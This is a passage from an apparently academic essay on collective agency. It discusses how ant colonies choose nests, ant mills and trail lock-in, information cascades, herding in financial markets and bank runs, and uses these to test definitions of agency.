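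The restriction made no visible difference to the colonies' choices when the nests were 45 centimetres apart, as all three colonies chose the good nest both times. When the nests were 10 centimetres apart, the other three colonies mostly split between the two, but they did so at least as often when ants could visit both. The median time before carrying began was 38 minutes in both conditions.

The doors did change how individual ants behaved. Ants that had found the poor nest and then failed to get into the good one kept searching, as the threshold rule predicts. They made about 4.3 further visits on average, compared with 2.3 for ants that could move from the poor nest to the good one. Even with the doors open, only 13 of the 115 active ants visited both nests, so few could have compared them. Six colonies are too few to rule out a small benefit from comparison, but the colonies didn't depend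 on it.

Other social insects get a similar result with different rules. *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality* (Yamamoto and Hasegawa, 2017) reports that workers of the ant *Myrmica kotukui* also give yes-or-no responses, but their thresholds vary. Ants whose thresholds lie between the qualities of two options say yes only to the better one, which helps it win a majority. Honeybee scouts, by contrast, recruit to almost any new nest site they find, but dance longer and faster for better ones.

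### Colonies and single ants on the same test

Researchers often describe ant colonies as "rational". In these experiments the word means only that the chooser's preferences are consistent, as Stephen Pratt, one of the biologists who worked on them, explains in *Ants more rational than humans* (2009). One common test adds a decoy, an option that is clearly worse than one of the others. A decoy shouldn't change which of the original options the chooser prefers, but it does change the preferences of honeybees, hummingbirds and people.

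Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes an experiment by Pratt and his student Susan Edwards on 26 colonies of acorn ants. The colonies split roughly equally between nest A, which was dark but had a wide entrance, and nest B, which was bright but had a narrow one. Edwards and Pratt then added a decoy, such as a nest like B but even brighter, which might have made B look better by comparison. They found no effect, but with 26 colonies, chance alone shifts the split by about ten percentage points, so they could have missed a weak one.

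That experiment tested only colonies. Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, also gave a similar choice to isolated ants. A lone ant's preference between the two nests switched depending on which decoy she had encountered, while whole colonies kept the same preferences with or without a decoy. The colonies had therefore removed a systematic bias. Averaging the ants' preferences would not have done this, because an average keeps any bias that all the members share.

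The likely explanation is that ants in a colony seldom encounter the conditions that produce the bias. An ant that knows of only one nest can't compare it with a decoy. Each member of a colony may still be just as biased as a lone ant.

Dividing the work also helps when there are many options. In an experiment described in ASU News' *New research shows ants share decision-making to lessen 'information overload'*, colonies and single ants chose among either two nests or eight, half of them unsuitable. Colonies did equally well with two or eight, but single ants did much worse with eight, and their choices were closer to random. Sasaki and Pratt (2012), in *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, traced the difference to how many nests each ant visits. An ant in a colony assesses only a few, while a lone ant has to assess many.

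Ant colonies don't always choose nests better than single ants do. *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult* (Sasaki et al., 2013) compares their choices between a dark nest and a lower-quality one that ranged from nearly as dark to very bright. Colonies were better than single ants at telling similar nests apart, but worse when the difference was obvious. For the easiest choices, *Madness of Crowds* (Yong, 2013) reports that single ants picked the darker nest 90% of the time and colonies only 80%.

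Recruitment explains both results. Positive feedback turns a slight difference in acceptance into a large difference in the number of ants at each nest, which helps when two nests are nearly alike. But if several ants happen to find the bright nest early, they can reach a quorum before support builds up for the dark one. The ants in the bright nest may not know that a better one exists. A lone ant usually visits both nests and can then easily notice the difference.

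Colonies and single ants also differ in how a second nest option affects their speed. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, measured how long each took to move the brood when one nest was available and when two were. Single ants took longer with two nests, which suggests that comparing them takes time, while colonies took less time with two.

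Independent groups of recruiters racing to fill different nests would produce the colonies' result. Suppose a nest takes either 60 or 120 minutes to fill, with equal probability. A colony with one nest available needs 90 minutes on average. With two nests, it needs 120 minutes only if both fill slowly, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average falls to 75 minutes.

The result for single ants is a problem for the threshold rule. Sasaki and colleagues show that an ant with no memory should usually settle in fewer visits when there are two nests, because she has an extra chance to find one she accepts. Real lone ants slowed down, so they presumably remember nests and compare them. The threshold rule may still describe ants in a colony, which rarely need to remember and compare nests. The two lines of research also used different species.

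*Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* (2019) varied how similar two nests were and reports that colonies chose faster when the nests were more alike, whereas single ants, like people, took longer. Deciding quickly makes sense when two options are nearly equal, because a colony loses little by choosing the worse one. But the colonies needn't have worked out how much time the choice deserved. If the experimenter makes the nests more alike by improving the worse one, both fill with ants quickly, so the colony decides sooner.

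Comparisons with lone ants exaggerate the colony's superiority because, as Sasaki and colleagues point out, workers rarely decide anything in isolation and natural selection hasn't shaped them to do well alone. A lone ant may be more like a part removed from a decision-maker than like a normal decision-maker.

### Do colonies contradict themselves?

Experience can change the choices of colonies that ignore decoys. In one experiment, colonies chose between a nest with a small entrance and one with a darker interior. Some then made several choices between nests that differed only in entrance size. Live Science's *Experience Influences Ants' Choices, Study Finds* reports that 10 of 26 colonies picked the small entrance before this training and 17 did so afterwards.

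A single fixed ranking of nests can't explain that shift. The shift resembles the path dependence of the pepper markets, except that the hidden part of the state is what the ants have learned rather than who owned what. It may even be sensible, since entrance size had recently been the only useful guide to which nest was better.

Tyler and colleagues found that colonies also respond to a nest's past. They let 30 colonies explore two nests for several days, one darker than the other, and then made the nests identical before forcing the colonies to move. Of the 24 colonies that settled in one nest, 18 chose the one that had been darker. In another experiment, one nest gradually darkened while the other brightened. Again the two ended up identical, and 18 of 25 colonies chose the one that had improved. The colonies could have been favoring improvement, but Tyler and colleagues acknowledge that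 they may simply have remembered which nest was darker the day before the change.

The most recent of these studies shows how hard it is to tell whether a colony has made a mistake. In *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, Chan, Weinberg and colleagues (2026) gave ten small colonies six pairs of nests that differed in brightness, ceiling height, entrance width, or a combination of these. When brightness differed, the colonies nearly always chose the dark nest, whatever its other features. When brightness was the same, they often failed to choose the nest the researchers had classed as better.

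In one pair, both nests were bright, but one had a high ceiling and a wide entrance, and the other a low ceiling and a narrow entrance. Only half the colonies moved, and all of those unexpectedly chose the nest with the low ceiling. But Chan and colleagues had kept the volume of the nests roughly constant, so the low nests had twice as much floor. The colonies may have wanted the space, so we can't call their choice an error without knowing what they were trying to get.

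The time the colonies took didn't vary significantly with the type or number of differences. This seems to conflict with the 2019 result, but only weakly, because the effect of the number of differences narrowly missed statistical significance and the colonies were also getting faster with practice. Chan and colleagues did not test single ants.

None of these experiments tests for the circular preferences that make a money pump possible. Such a test would have to offer a colony at least three nests, two at a time. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* cites experiments in which individual wasps and honeybees had circular preferences about food. A colony could be prone to other kinds of inconsistency but not to circular preferences, or the reverse.

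### A rule of thumb or a mind?

The threshold rule can explain why decoys fail without giving the colony any grasp of its options. Suppose scouts find all the nests equally often and accept nests A, B and decoy D with probabilities $g_A$, $g_B$ and $g_D$ on each visit. If a scout searches until she accepts one, the chance that she ends up at A is

$$P(A) = \frac{g_A}{g_A + g_B + g_D}$$

and the formula for B is the same with $g_B$ on top. The ratio of the two is $g_A / g_B$, with or without the decoy. If scouts accept A and B half the time and the decoy a tenth of the time, about 45% end up at A, 45% at B and 9% at the decoy. The decoy takes support from A and B equally. As researchers quoted by the University of Bristol put it, a threshold gives an absolute assessment, so it avoids the errors that come from comparing things.

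Consistent choice is therefore weak evidence of a mind. It is evidence that the colony's procedure keeps options from interfering with each other, which can happen simply because individual ants don't know about the other options. Similarly, an auction's rules can make random bidders look like shrewd traders. The consistency also covers a narrow range of decisions. Insects with similar recruitment habits can do badly at other tasks, as when army ants follow a looping trail or a colony's trail leads to the worse of two food sources.

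Other biologists argue that the analogy with a mind is useful anyway, since a neuron doesn't know what the brain is deciding either. *The Bayesian Superorganism* (Hunt, Franks and Baddeley, 2020) treats an exploring colony as a method for sampling an unknown landscape. Such methods send a point on a random walk that spends most of its time where the probability is highest, and they waste effort when the point keeps returning to places it has already searched. Hunt and colleagues found evidence that rock ants leave chemical marks on ground they have explored, which nestmates can use to search elsewhere. When they added the same kind of marking to a sampling algorithm, it performed better. On this reading, the marks are the colony's memory, since they are stored outside every ant.

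Nest choice only partly fits a Bayesian description. With acceptance rates of 76% for the good nest and 24% for the poor one, each acceptance should, by Bayes' rule, multiply the odds that a nest is the good one by about 3, and each rejection should divide them by about 3. But a quorum depends only on the number of acceptances. Ten acceptances are overwhelming evidence for a nest if no scout rejects it and overwhelming evidence against it if thirty do, yet the nest holds ten supporters either way. Speed makes up for some of the lost information, because a poor nest usually fills more slowly. That correction fails when scouts find the poor nest much earlier than the good one, which is how colonies make mistakes in easy choices.

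The threshold rule and the Bayesian description can both be true, because the rule describes what each ant does and the Bayesian description covers what problem the colony solves and how close it comes to the best solution. The Bayesian description is worth having if it leads to discoveries that the rule alone would not suggest, as it arguably did by prompting the search for a memory outside the ants. Such discoveries wouldn't show that the colony has beliefs in any richer sense.

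Comparisons between colonies and brains also need scrutiny. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* argues that honeybee colonies might obey the laws that relate stimuli to responses in people and other animals, but its result comes from a mathematical model of house-hunting bees, not from measurements of colonies. Under one of those laws, decisions take longer when there are more options. Lone *Temnothorax* ants showed this brain-like pattern, but colonies decided faster with two nests than with one.

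*Collective versus individual cognition in decision-making by ant colonies* (Pratt, Sasaki and Shaffer, 2010) describes a tension between choices that emerge from many poorly informed insects and the considerable abilities of each insect. The door experiment partly resolves this tension for nest choice. No ant had been inside both nests when the colony reached its quorum, so no well-informed ant could have been responsible for the choice.

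### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

Tests of consistency apply to anything that chooses, even a rock that refuses every trade. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde are more interested in what makes something a distinct system with a stake in what happens. They set three conditions:

- Individuality means that the system's own processes create and maintain the distinction between it and its surroundings. A line drawn by an observer isn't enough.
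- Asymmetry means that although system and environment always affect each other, the system actively shapes the exchange. A fish swimming against a current does this, and a floating log doesn't.
- Normativity means that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system's need to keep itself going. A thermostat can fail too, but only by a standard that its owner has set.

A bacterium that swims towards the sugar it lives on meets all three conditions. It doesn't need to represent a goal, search through plans or have language.

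Ant colonies hold together as units fairly well. Ants distinguish nestmates from strangers by smell, and the colony replaces workers that die, so it can outlast nearly all the ants that once belonged to it. A colony's boundary is looser than a cell's, since colonies sometimes divide between two nests. But one colony that Chan and colleagues tested divided twice and reunited both times, which suggests that the ants maintain its unity.

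Colonies also shape their exchanges with the world. They leave a damaged nest, decide where to put the brood, and send out more foragers when food is plentiful. Rabaud would have insisted that only the individual ants meet the condition of asymmetry. The best reply to him is the quorum. Ants switch from leading nestmates to carrying them because of how many ants are in a nest, and that number is a fact about the group.

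The standard for a good nest is also plausibly the colony's own. A damp or exposed nest endangers the brood and the queen, and with them the colony's future, regardless of what a biologist hoped to see. Whether a given choice was good by that standard is harder to show, because most experiments record which nest a colony picked but not whether it then thrived.

Most markets don't meet the condition of individuality. The tin market, for example, doesn't maintain a membership, and people drift in and out whenever they buy something made of tin. Its prices influence mining and manufacturing, but the miners and manufacturers are part of the market, so it's hard to say which exchanges with an environment it regulates. It also has no upkeep of its own. If everyone switched to aluminium, the tin market would disappear without anything having gone wrong by its own standards. An organised exchange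 comes closer because it has staff, premises and rules for admitting traders, but the company running the exchange meets the conditions, rather than the market itself.

Firms are in between. They hire and dismiss people, own property, and decide what to buy and sell, so they have a boundary and actively shape their dealings. They also have to cover their costs, which gives them something like a norm of survival. But a firm depends heavily on courts and registries to keep it distinct, and its owners may close it while it is still healthy to get their money back. We would say the firm had then failed at what it was trying to do only if its norms could differ from its owners'.

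### When is a colony a unit of adaptation?

Evolutionary biologists, who call some colonies superorganisms, have a separate test for whether a colony is one thing. *The superorganism account of human sociality* (Kesebir, 2012) lists unity of action and little heritable variation within the group among the usual features of a superorganism. *Capturing the Superorganism* (Gardner and Grafen, 2009) proposes a stricter criterion, meant to establish when biologists may treat a group as if natural selection had designed it to maximize the group's fitness.

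Selection can act between groups and within them. Suppose that $z$ is a heritable trait, such as how many eggs a worker lays, and $w$ is the number of offspring an individual has. If offspring have the same trait as their parents on average and the groups are equally large, the change in the average trait over one generation is

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(W_k, Z_k) + \operatorname{E}\left[\operatorname{Cov}_k(w, z)\right]$$

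where $W_k$ and $Z_k$ are the averages for group $k$. The first term is positive if groups with more of the trait do better than other groups. The second is positive if individuals with more of it do better than others in the same group. A trait can spread through the second term while harming every group that has it.

Gardner and Grafen conclude that one can treat the group as the maximizer only if there is no selection within it, so the second term must be zero for every trait. This can happen in two ways. If the members are genetically identical, $z$ doesn't vary within the group. If the group completely suppresses competition, all members have the same expected reproductive success, so $w$ doesn't vary with $z$. Strong selection between groups isn't enough, because what evolves may then be a compromise between selection at the two levels.

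Honeybees are the standard example of suppression. Workers don't mate, but they can lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into males. A worker passes on more of her genes by raising her own son (relatedness 1/2) than by raising the queen's son (1/4). So, other things being equal, each worker would do best if she were the only worker who could reproduce.

Her relatedness to another worker's son depends on the queen. If the queen has mated with $n$ males that father equal shares of the workers, it is on average

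$$\frac{1}{8} + \frac{1}{4n}$$

If the queen has mated with one male, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is 3/8, compared with 1/4 to the queen's sons, so more of her genes are passed on if her sisters lay the male eggs. If the queen has had ten mates, the average falls to 0.15, and the worker does better if the queen lays them. Honeybee queens usually have ten or more mates. In 1989 Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher reported that honeybee workers removed almost all the eggs laid by other workers within a day and were much more tolerant of the queen's, a behaviour called worker policing. In honeybee colonies with a queen, only about one male in a thousand is a worker's son.

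One objection is that even this policing is incomplete. Some worker eggs survive, workers lay in large numbers once a colony loses its queen, and some honeybee strains evade policing altogether. Defenders can answer that no organism would pass a perfectly strict test either, since cancers and selfish genes compete inside animals. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the condition a matter of degree, and someone then has to decide how much competition to allow.

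In 2012, the philosophers Samir Okasha and Cédric Paternotte raised a more technical difficulty. They showed that natural selection can be connected to the idea of a group maximizing its fitness in more than one way, and that the conclusion about groups depends partly on which connection a biologist adopts. Biologists can also separate group selection from individual selection by testing whether being in a certain kind of group affects an individual's success, after accounting for the individual's own trait. This method doesn't always give the same result as the equation above.

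The condition has another problem as a definition of agency: it tests whose interests a group's adaptations serve, not whether the group can choose. A patch of genetically identical plants meets it without coordinating anything, and a firm could never meet it, because firms don't reproduce through their employees' children.

A worker who would gain from laying her own eggs still benefits from a dark, safe nest, so the ants have almost nothing to disagree about in the nest experiments, whether or not the colony polices reproduction. This helps explain why they look so unified there.

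## What do ant mills, information cascades and herding reveal?

A colony of acorn ants that picks the brighter of two nests makes a fairly small mistake. Groups sometimes fail much more badly, even though every member follows a rule that normally works. These failures are a good test for definitions of agency, because to call something a failure we have to say what the group was trying to do, and it may not have been trying to do anything.

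### How an ant mill forms and ends

The naturalist William Beebe described the most famous ant mill in 1921. Army ants had nested beside an outhouse near his laboratory in Guyana, and his party had killed about three-quarters of them with chemicals. At six the next morning he found a column of ants, six abreast in many places, running from the outhouse to the river and back. Most were carrying eggs or larvae, as army ants do when they move to a new nest. But the two ends of the column met, so the ants were walking in a circle 1,200 feet around.

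The ants kept going past midnight. By the second morning, many had dropped their loads and slowed down. Eventually one exhausted ant strayed off along the beach, several others followed her scent, and what was left of the column trailed after them into the jungle.

Popular accounts usually end more grimly than Beebe's. In James Surowiecki's version, reposted online as *Chapter Three, Part I* (2010), the ants circled for two days until most of them died. Beebe described a dwindling column, but he didn't say that most of the ants had died, and he left open whether the survivors would regroup. Surowiecki also repeats Beebe's figure of two and a half hours for each lap, which doesn't fit Beebe's measurements. Beebe timed the ants at 2 to 2¾ inches per second, and at that speed a 1,200-foot lap takes between one and a half and two hours.

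Some mills may well end in mass death. The biologist Frédéric Delsuc wrote in 2003 that the ants run in a packed circle "until they all die from exhaustion" (quoted in the New Statesman). He was citing the army ant researcher Theodore Schneirla. In *A unique case of circular milling in ants*, Schneirla (1944) compares a mill in the open and an earlier one that Wheeler had seen in the laboratory with the circular processions of caterpillars and schooling fish. So mills can end in more than one way, and Beebe's ants are a poor example of the deadly kind.

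*Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants* (Couzin and Franks, 2002) reports that ant mills form when a moderate number of ants lose contact with their colony and can't leave a small area. This happens in laboratories and, in the wild, during exceptionally severe rainstorms.

The simulated ants in Couzin and Franks's computer model follow a scent trail, although people often say that each ant in a mill follows the one in front. Each simulated ant compares the scent at its two antennae and turns towards the stronger side, but turns away from any ant it is about to bump into. Fifty ants start at random places on a looped trail, facing either way. By chance, slightly more go in one direction. Those going the other way have more head-on meetings, which turn some of them around, so the majority grows until all the ants are circling in the same direction.

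In the model, traffic on a circular trail becomes one-way only if the ants are moderately sensitive to each other. If they turn too slowly, they cause jams, and if they turn too readily, they never settle on a direction. Because the model starts with a closed loop, it explains why traffic becomes one-way but not how the loop formed.

The same habits serve army ants well at other times. They are almost blind, yet a single raid can involve 200,000 foragers and bring home more than 30,000 prey items. Couzin and Franks suggest that the tendency to follow the majority helps a colony choose a direction for its raid. Individual ants on a raid also seem to have some sense of where they are going. If someone makes an ant turn around on the trail, she soon turns back, whether or not she meets other ants. This sense of direction makes stable two-way traffic possible, which biologists haven't seen in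 a mill.

### Staying on the long path

Ants can also get stuck on a route that works but is longer than necessary. Ribeiro, Helene and colleagues (2009) explain in *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails* that foragers on many trails keep adding scent, which constantly evaporates. If a short path and a long one are both available from the start, the short one tends to attract more ants and the long one fades. But once a trail is well established, colonies seem unable to switch to a short cut that appears later, because the few ants that happen to try it can't lay enough scent to compete.

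Suppose ants at a fork choose between two branches in proportion to the square of each branch's scent. If the old, long branch smells ten times as strong as the new, short one, only one ant in 101 takes the short branch. Once the scents adjust to match the traffic, the long branch smells a hundred times as strong, and after the next adjustment, ten thousand times. If the ants chose in proportion to the scent itself, the ratio would stay at ten to one. So the colony abandons the short branch because its ants respond disproportionately to stronger scents, not because any ant prefers the longer route.

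Several things limit this feedback. Evaporation weakens trails that ants stop using. When a trail gets congested, black garden ants divide their traffic between routes, according to *Stability and Responsiveness in a Self-Organized Living Architecture*. In Couzin and Franks's model, a very strong trail can saturate an ant's antennae, so she can't tell which side smells stronger and is more likely to wander off.

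Some insects have signals that discourage others from following a trail or advertising a nest site. Elva Robinson and colleagues reported in 2005 that Pharaoh's ants mark unrewarding branches of a trail with a repellent scent, a "no entry" signal. Honeybee scouts that favour one nest site butt their heads against bees dancing for another, which makes the dancers more likely to stop.

Ribeiro and colleagues also found that leaf-cutter ants are more flexible than the usual account of trails implies. They connected nests to food by two incomplete bridges. An ant could reach the food only by dropping off the end of one bridge, and get home only by dropping off the end of the other. The scent, the landmarks and her memory of the outward journey would all lead her back to the wrong bridge. Still, 22 of the 25 nests learned to forage this way, and in a closer comparison with ordinary nests, they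 no longer differed in how much they brought home by the fourth day.

The ants had learned to navigate by the light. In darkness the one-way system broke down, although nests with ordinary two-way bridges managed well. When the researchers moved the lamp to the opposite side, the share of laden ants that set off in the right direction fell from 76% to 49% in one trial and from 69% to 51% in another. But these ants had to find a new way home or go hungry, because the old route had become impossible. A colony with a long trail that still brings in food doesn't face that pressure.

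### Why sensible people copy a mistake

The New Statesman compared the Reddit users who tried to identify the Boston Marathon bombers in 2013 to an ant mill, following one another in circles with no way to check whether they were right. But people can mislead one another even when each of them reasons perfectly. In an information cascade, each person ignores her own evidence and copies those who went before, because copying gives her the best chance of being right.

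Abhijit Banerjee published one model of this in 1992. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents another that is easier to work through. Suppose doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a new treatment, which is equally likely to be good or bad. Each doctor has private evidence that points the right way with probability $q > 1/2$. Each can see what earlier doctors decided, but not their evidence.

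The first doctor follows her own evidence. If the second doctor's evidence agrees with her decision, he makes the same one. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Now suppose the first two doctors have adopted the treatment and the third doctor's evidence is against it. The first doctor's evidence must have been favourable. The second's probably was too, although he may have had unfavourable evidence and tossed a coin. The third doctor should therefore think the treatment is good with probability $(1+q)/3$, which is always more than one-half. She adopts it, as she would have done with favourable evidence, so the fourth doctor learns nothing from her decision. He is in the same position as she was, and so is everyone after him.

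If the treatment is in fact good, the first two decisions can go as follows:

| First two doctors | Probability | When q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | $q(1+q)/2$ | 48% |
| Both reject | $(1-q)(2-q)/2$ | 28% |
| One of each | $q(1-q)$ | 24% |

If they decide differently, their evidence must have conflicted, so it cancels out and the third doctor starts afresh. The process then repeats with the next pair. The chance of ending up in a wrong cascade is therefore the chance that a pair both reject, divided by the chance that a pair agree:

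$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{(1-q)(2-q)}{2(1-q+q^2)}$$

For $q = 0.6$ this is about 37%. A doctor who ignored everyone else would be wrong 40% of the time, so watching any number of colleagues barely helps her. But if 101 doctors revealed their own evidence and went with the majority, they would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

Cascades also start quickly. With these numbers, the chance that ten doctors decide without starting one is less than one in a thousand. The result depends on the order in which the evidence arrives. Two favourable pieces followed by two unfavourable ones lead everyone to adopt, while the reverse order leads everyone to reject.

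Cascades usually disappear if people can adjust their choices finely, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of later research. A doctor who could prescribe any dose would choose a slightly lower one if her evidence were unfavourable, and her colleagues could learn from that. Banerjee's model is an exception because it rewards only an exactly right choice, as when people dig for treasure. Someone who thinks an earlier digger may have found the right spot does better to dig there than a foot away, so small differences in what people know don't show in where they dig.

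Cascades in the strict sense also require that nobody's private evidence outweighs the crowd's. If people occasionally get very strong private evidence, someone will eventually act against the crowd and the others will learn from it, though this may take a very long time.

The follower in an ant tandem run inspects the nest herself before recruiting others, so her recruitment adds new information. The third doctor in an information cascade also inspects the evidence, but her decision no longer depends on it. Copying can therefore be harmless, but it becomes harmful when later members add nothing to what the first few knew.

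### Cascades in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in 1997. Volunteers in groups of six guessed which of two urns the experimenters were using. One urn held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, and the other held the reverse. Each person privately saw one ball, which went back into the urn, and then announced a guess to the group. A correct guess earned \$2. In the main version, the early guesses made a cascade possible in 56 rounds, and one formed in 41 of them.

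People don't copy others quite as readily as a perfect reasoner would. Georg Weizsäcker analysed 13 experiments of this kind in 2010 and found that the average person went against her own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were more than two to one. A perfect reasoner would do so at any odds above even.

This stubbornness hurts the person who shows it but may help those who come later, since her choice reveals what she knows. If doctors who are torn always follow their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, the chance of a wrong cascade falls from 37% to 31% when $q = 0.6$. Bikhchandani and colleagues similarly note in their survey that overconfident people can improve everyone else's decisions by trusting themselves too much.

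The survey cites experiments in which even professional traders from the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices against their own signals. It also cites evidence from outside the laboratory that patients have turned down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had refused those kidneys.

### A consensus that one report can undo

A cascade rests on the two decisions that started it, even after a hundred doctors have adopted the treatment. An outsider might overestimate the evidence by thinking that all hundred had found the treatment convincing. For $q = 0.6$, the first two decisions make the treatment about 63% likely to be good. Suppose a public report then comes out against the treatment, and is no more reliable than one doctor's private evidence. If the next doctor's own evidence is also unfavourable, the probability falls to about 43%, and she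 rejects the treatment.

Even the possibility of change can be enough to reverse a cascade. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a case where $q$ is 0.9 and there is a 5% chance that the better option has switched after 100 people have chosen. The next person knows about this chance and relies on her own evidence again, which may start a new cascade. The chance that the crowd reverses itself is more than 9%, nearly twice the chance that the better option has switched. An observer could mistake the reversal for a group changing its mind about the facts, or even changing its goals.

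### Prices make copying expensive

The doctors in this model all face the same cost, however many have adopted the treatment. But in a financial market, buying pushes up the price. *Informational Cascades in Financial Economics* (Romano, 2009) shows why this matters, using an asset that is equally likely to turn out to be worth \$1 or nothing and traders whose private signals are right two-thirds of the time.

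The asset first costs 50 cents. A trader with a good signal buys it, and everyone can infer her signal, so the price rises to 67 cents. If the second trader also has a good signal, he thinks the asset is worth 80 cents and buys. If his signal is bad, he thinks it's worth 50 cents and sells. Either way, his trade reveals his signal, and the price adjusts again. The third trader is in the same position, and no cascade ever starts, because the price already reflects what earlier trades revealed and traders gain nothing by copying them.

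Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky proved a general version of this in 1998. They also showed that herding can return when traders are uncertain about more than one thing, because a single price can't reflect them all. They defined herding as when a trader who would at first have sold decides to buy after seeing others buy, or the reverse.

In their first example, the traders know whether there is any news about the asset, but the dealer who sets the price doesn't. The dealer thinks news is unlikely and raises the price only slightly when orders come in. Suppose two informed traders buy and the price reaches only 52 cents. A third trader who knows that both had good signals should value the asset at about 67 cents even if her own signal is bad. So she buys, and the herd grows until the dealer catches up. This can't produce a bubble, though, because herding happens only while the price is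 moving slowly.

Avery and Zemsky produced a bubble by adding uncertainty about how well informed the traders were. In one simulation, a run of purchases eventually convinced the dealer that there was good news and that many traders knew it for certain, so the price jumped to nearly \$1. At that price the poorly informed traders stopped buying, and there was so little trading that the dealer realized few traders had been well informed. The price fell back to about 50 cents. Romano notes that the economist Christophe Chamley wasn't convinced that this matters much in practice, because it requires an unlikely situation and a particular sequence of traders.

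Trading costs can also keep information hidden. In a model by In Ho Lee, people with weak signals don't trade because their expected profit wouldn't cover the fixed cost of trading. If someone with a strong signal then trades against the prevailing view, everyone who was waiting may trade at once, making the price crash or soar.

Romano reports that laboratory experiments broadly support the theory, as flexible prices seem to discourage herding. Herding is much harder to study in real markets, where researchers can't see what traders privately believed. If a thousand people sell shares on the same morning, they may be copying one another or responding to the same news.

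### Bank runs are different

People can also act alike because their pay-offs depend on what others do, even if they learn nothing from each other. Suppose 100 people have each put \$100 in a bank, which has lent the money out. If they all wait, each will get \$110. But if the bank has to sell its loans in a hurry, it will raise only \$8,000, enough to repay 80 people.

Nobody wants to withdraw early if the others will wait. But if everyone else is rushing to the bank, a depositor who waits gets nothing, while one who joins the rush has an 80% chance of getting her \$100 back. She should run even if she knows that the bank's loans are good. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the classic model of such runs in 1983.

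In a cascade, people are mistaken about something, and a little public information can correct the mistake. Because the depositors in this example needn't be mistaken about anything, an announcement that the loans are sound won't stop the run unless it also convinces them that the others will leave their money in. Deposit insurance stops the run because it makes waiting safe whatever the others do. Actual bank panics can involve both mechanisms, since a queue outside a bank may be evidence that the bank is in trouble as well as a reason to worry about being last.

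### Is circling a goal or a failure?

Beebe's ants seem to pass Flint's test for an optimizing system. At noon on the first day, heavy rain thinned the column until it had almost disappeared, but when the sun came out the lines rejoined and the ants kept circling. Couzin and Franks's simulated ants also end up circling in one direction from many starting positions. A definition based on attractors therefore counts the mill as optimizing for circling, at least until the ants are exhausted.

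Flint could accept this, just as he accepts that a ball rolling into a valley is optimizing in a weak sense. But his definition then gives no reason to regard the mill as a failure, because an army-ant column that reaches a new nest and one that walks in circles have just reached different target sets.

How robust a cascade is depends on how we describe its target. If the target is that all the doctors adopt the treatment, the system isn't very robust, because one public report can undo it. If the target is that all the doctors do the same thing, it's highly robust, because they soon fall into a new cascade whenever something breaks the old one. But no doctor in the model wants conformity for its own sake, since each only wants to be right.

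Circling isn't always a malfunction, either. *Plant–animal worms round themselves up in circular mills on the beach* suggests that one species of beach worm uses mills to gather into dense films that catch sunlight. If that is correct, circling is useful to the worms but disastrous for the ants, so the movement alone doesn't show whether a group is malfunctioning.

A definition based on goals must specify whose goal the mill defeats. Each ant succeeds in following the trail, so the natural candidate is the colony, which needs workers and brood to survive. Barandiaran and colleagues' normativity condition fits this well because it sets a standard based on what the colony needs to keep itself going, and the mill fails to meet that standard.

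The ants in a mill are usually a group that has lost contact with its colony, on Couzin and Franks's account, and the colony may be doing well elsewhere. Their circling is therefore little evidence of what the colony can do. Beebe's case is harder to dismiss because his ants were trying to move the brood and may have been all that remained of the colony. However, most of the colony had just been poisoned, so the case may not show what a healthy colony can do.

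The doctors' individual goals are not defeated in this way. Each makes the best choice she can, and in a long line she is slightly more likely to be right than she would be alone. The group fails only in comparison with what the doctors could have achieved by pooling their evidence. They all want to choose correctly and have no conflict of interest, so sharing a goal is not enough to make a group good at pursuing it. The depositors would also all prefer that everyone wait, but they have no way to act on that preference together.

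### Does failure show that there was no agent?

One could conclude from an ant mill that the colony was never an agent. An agent would presumably notice that it was getting nowhere and try something else, but nothing in the column did. The ants followed the same rules as on a successful march, but on a looped trail, so perhaps earlier marches succeeded only because trails don't usually form loops.

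That argument would rule out too much. In 2009 Jan Souman and colleagues reported that people trying to walk straight through a large forest went in circles when the sky was overcast, and some crossed their own paths without noticing. Walkers who could see the sun kept a nearly straight course. The people who circled were still agents, because they had a goal and only lacked the information they needed to reach it. Beebe thought of his ants in much the same way, writing of a "Spirit of the Army" that guided them in normal life but was helpless in the mill.

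The second reading is more plausible for colonies in general, but if every success counts as evidence of agency and every failure only marks the limits of the agent's competence, no observation could count against the claim that a colony is an agent. Someone who makes that claim therefore has to predict where the colony will fail. If the lost walkers steer by the sun, for example, they should go astray under cloud and recover when it clears. The corresponding prediction for an army-ant column is that it will fail when its trail closes on itself. That prediction is correct, but it follows just as easily from the trail-following rule, without assuming that the column has a goal.

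What a system does after failing is better evidence of agency than the failure itself. The lost walkers could have stopped, admitted they were lost and waited for the sun. Ribeiro's leaf-cutter ants stopped using cues that no longer worked and learned a new one, though individual ants seem to have done the learning, not the colony as a whole. The ants in Beebe's mill kept circling until a worn-out ant strayed from the path, and the others followed her for the same reason they had followed the circle.

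Some human groups have procedures to discourage members from copying one another. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior judges couldn't follow the senior ones. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that some courts, including those of the US Navy, still vote in this order.

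## Does a firm or a bureaucracy have goals of its own?

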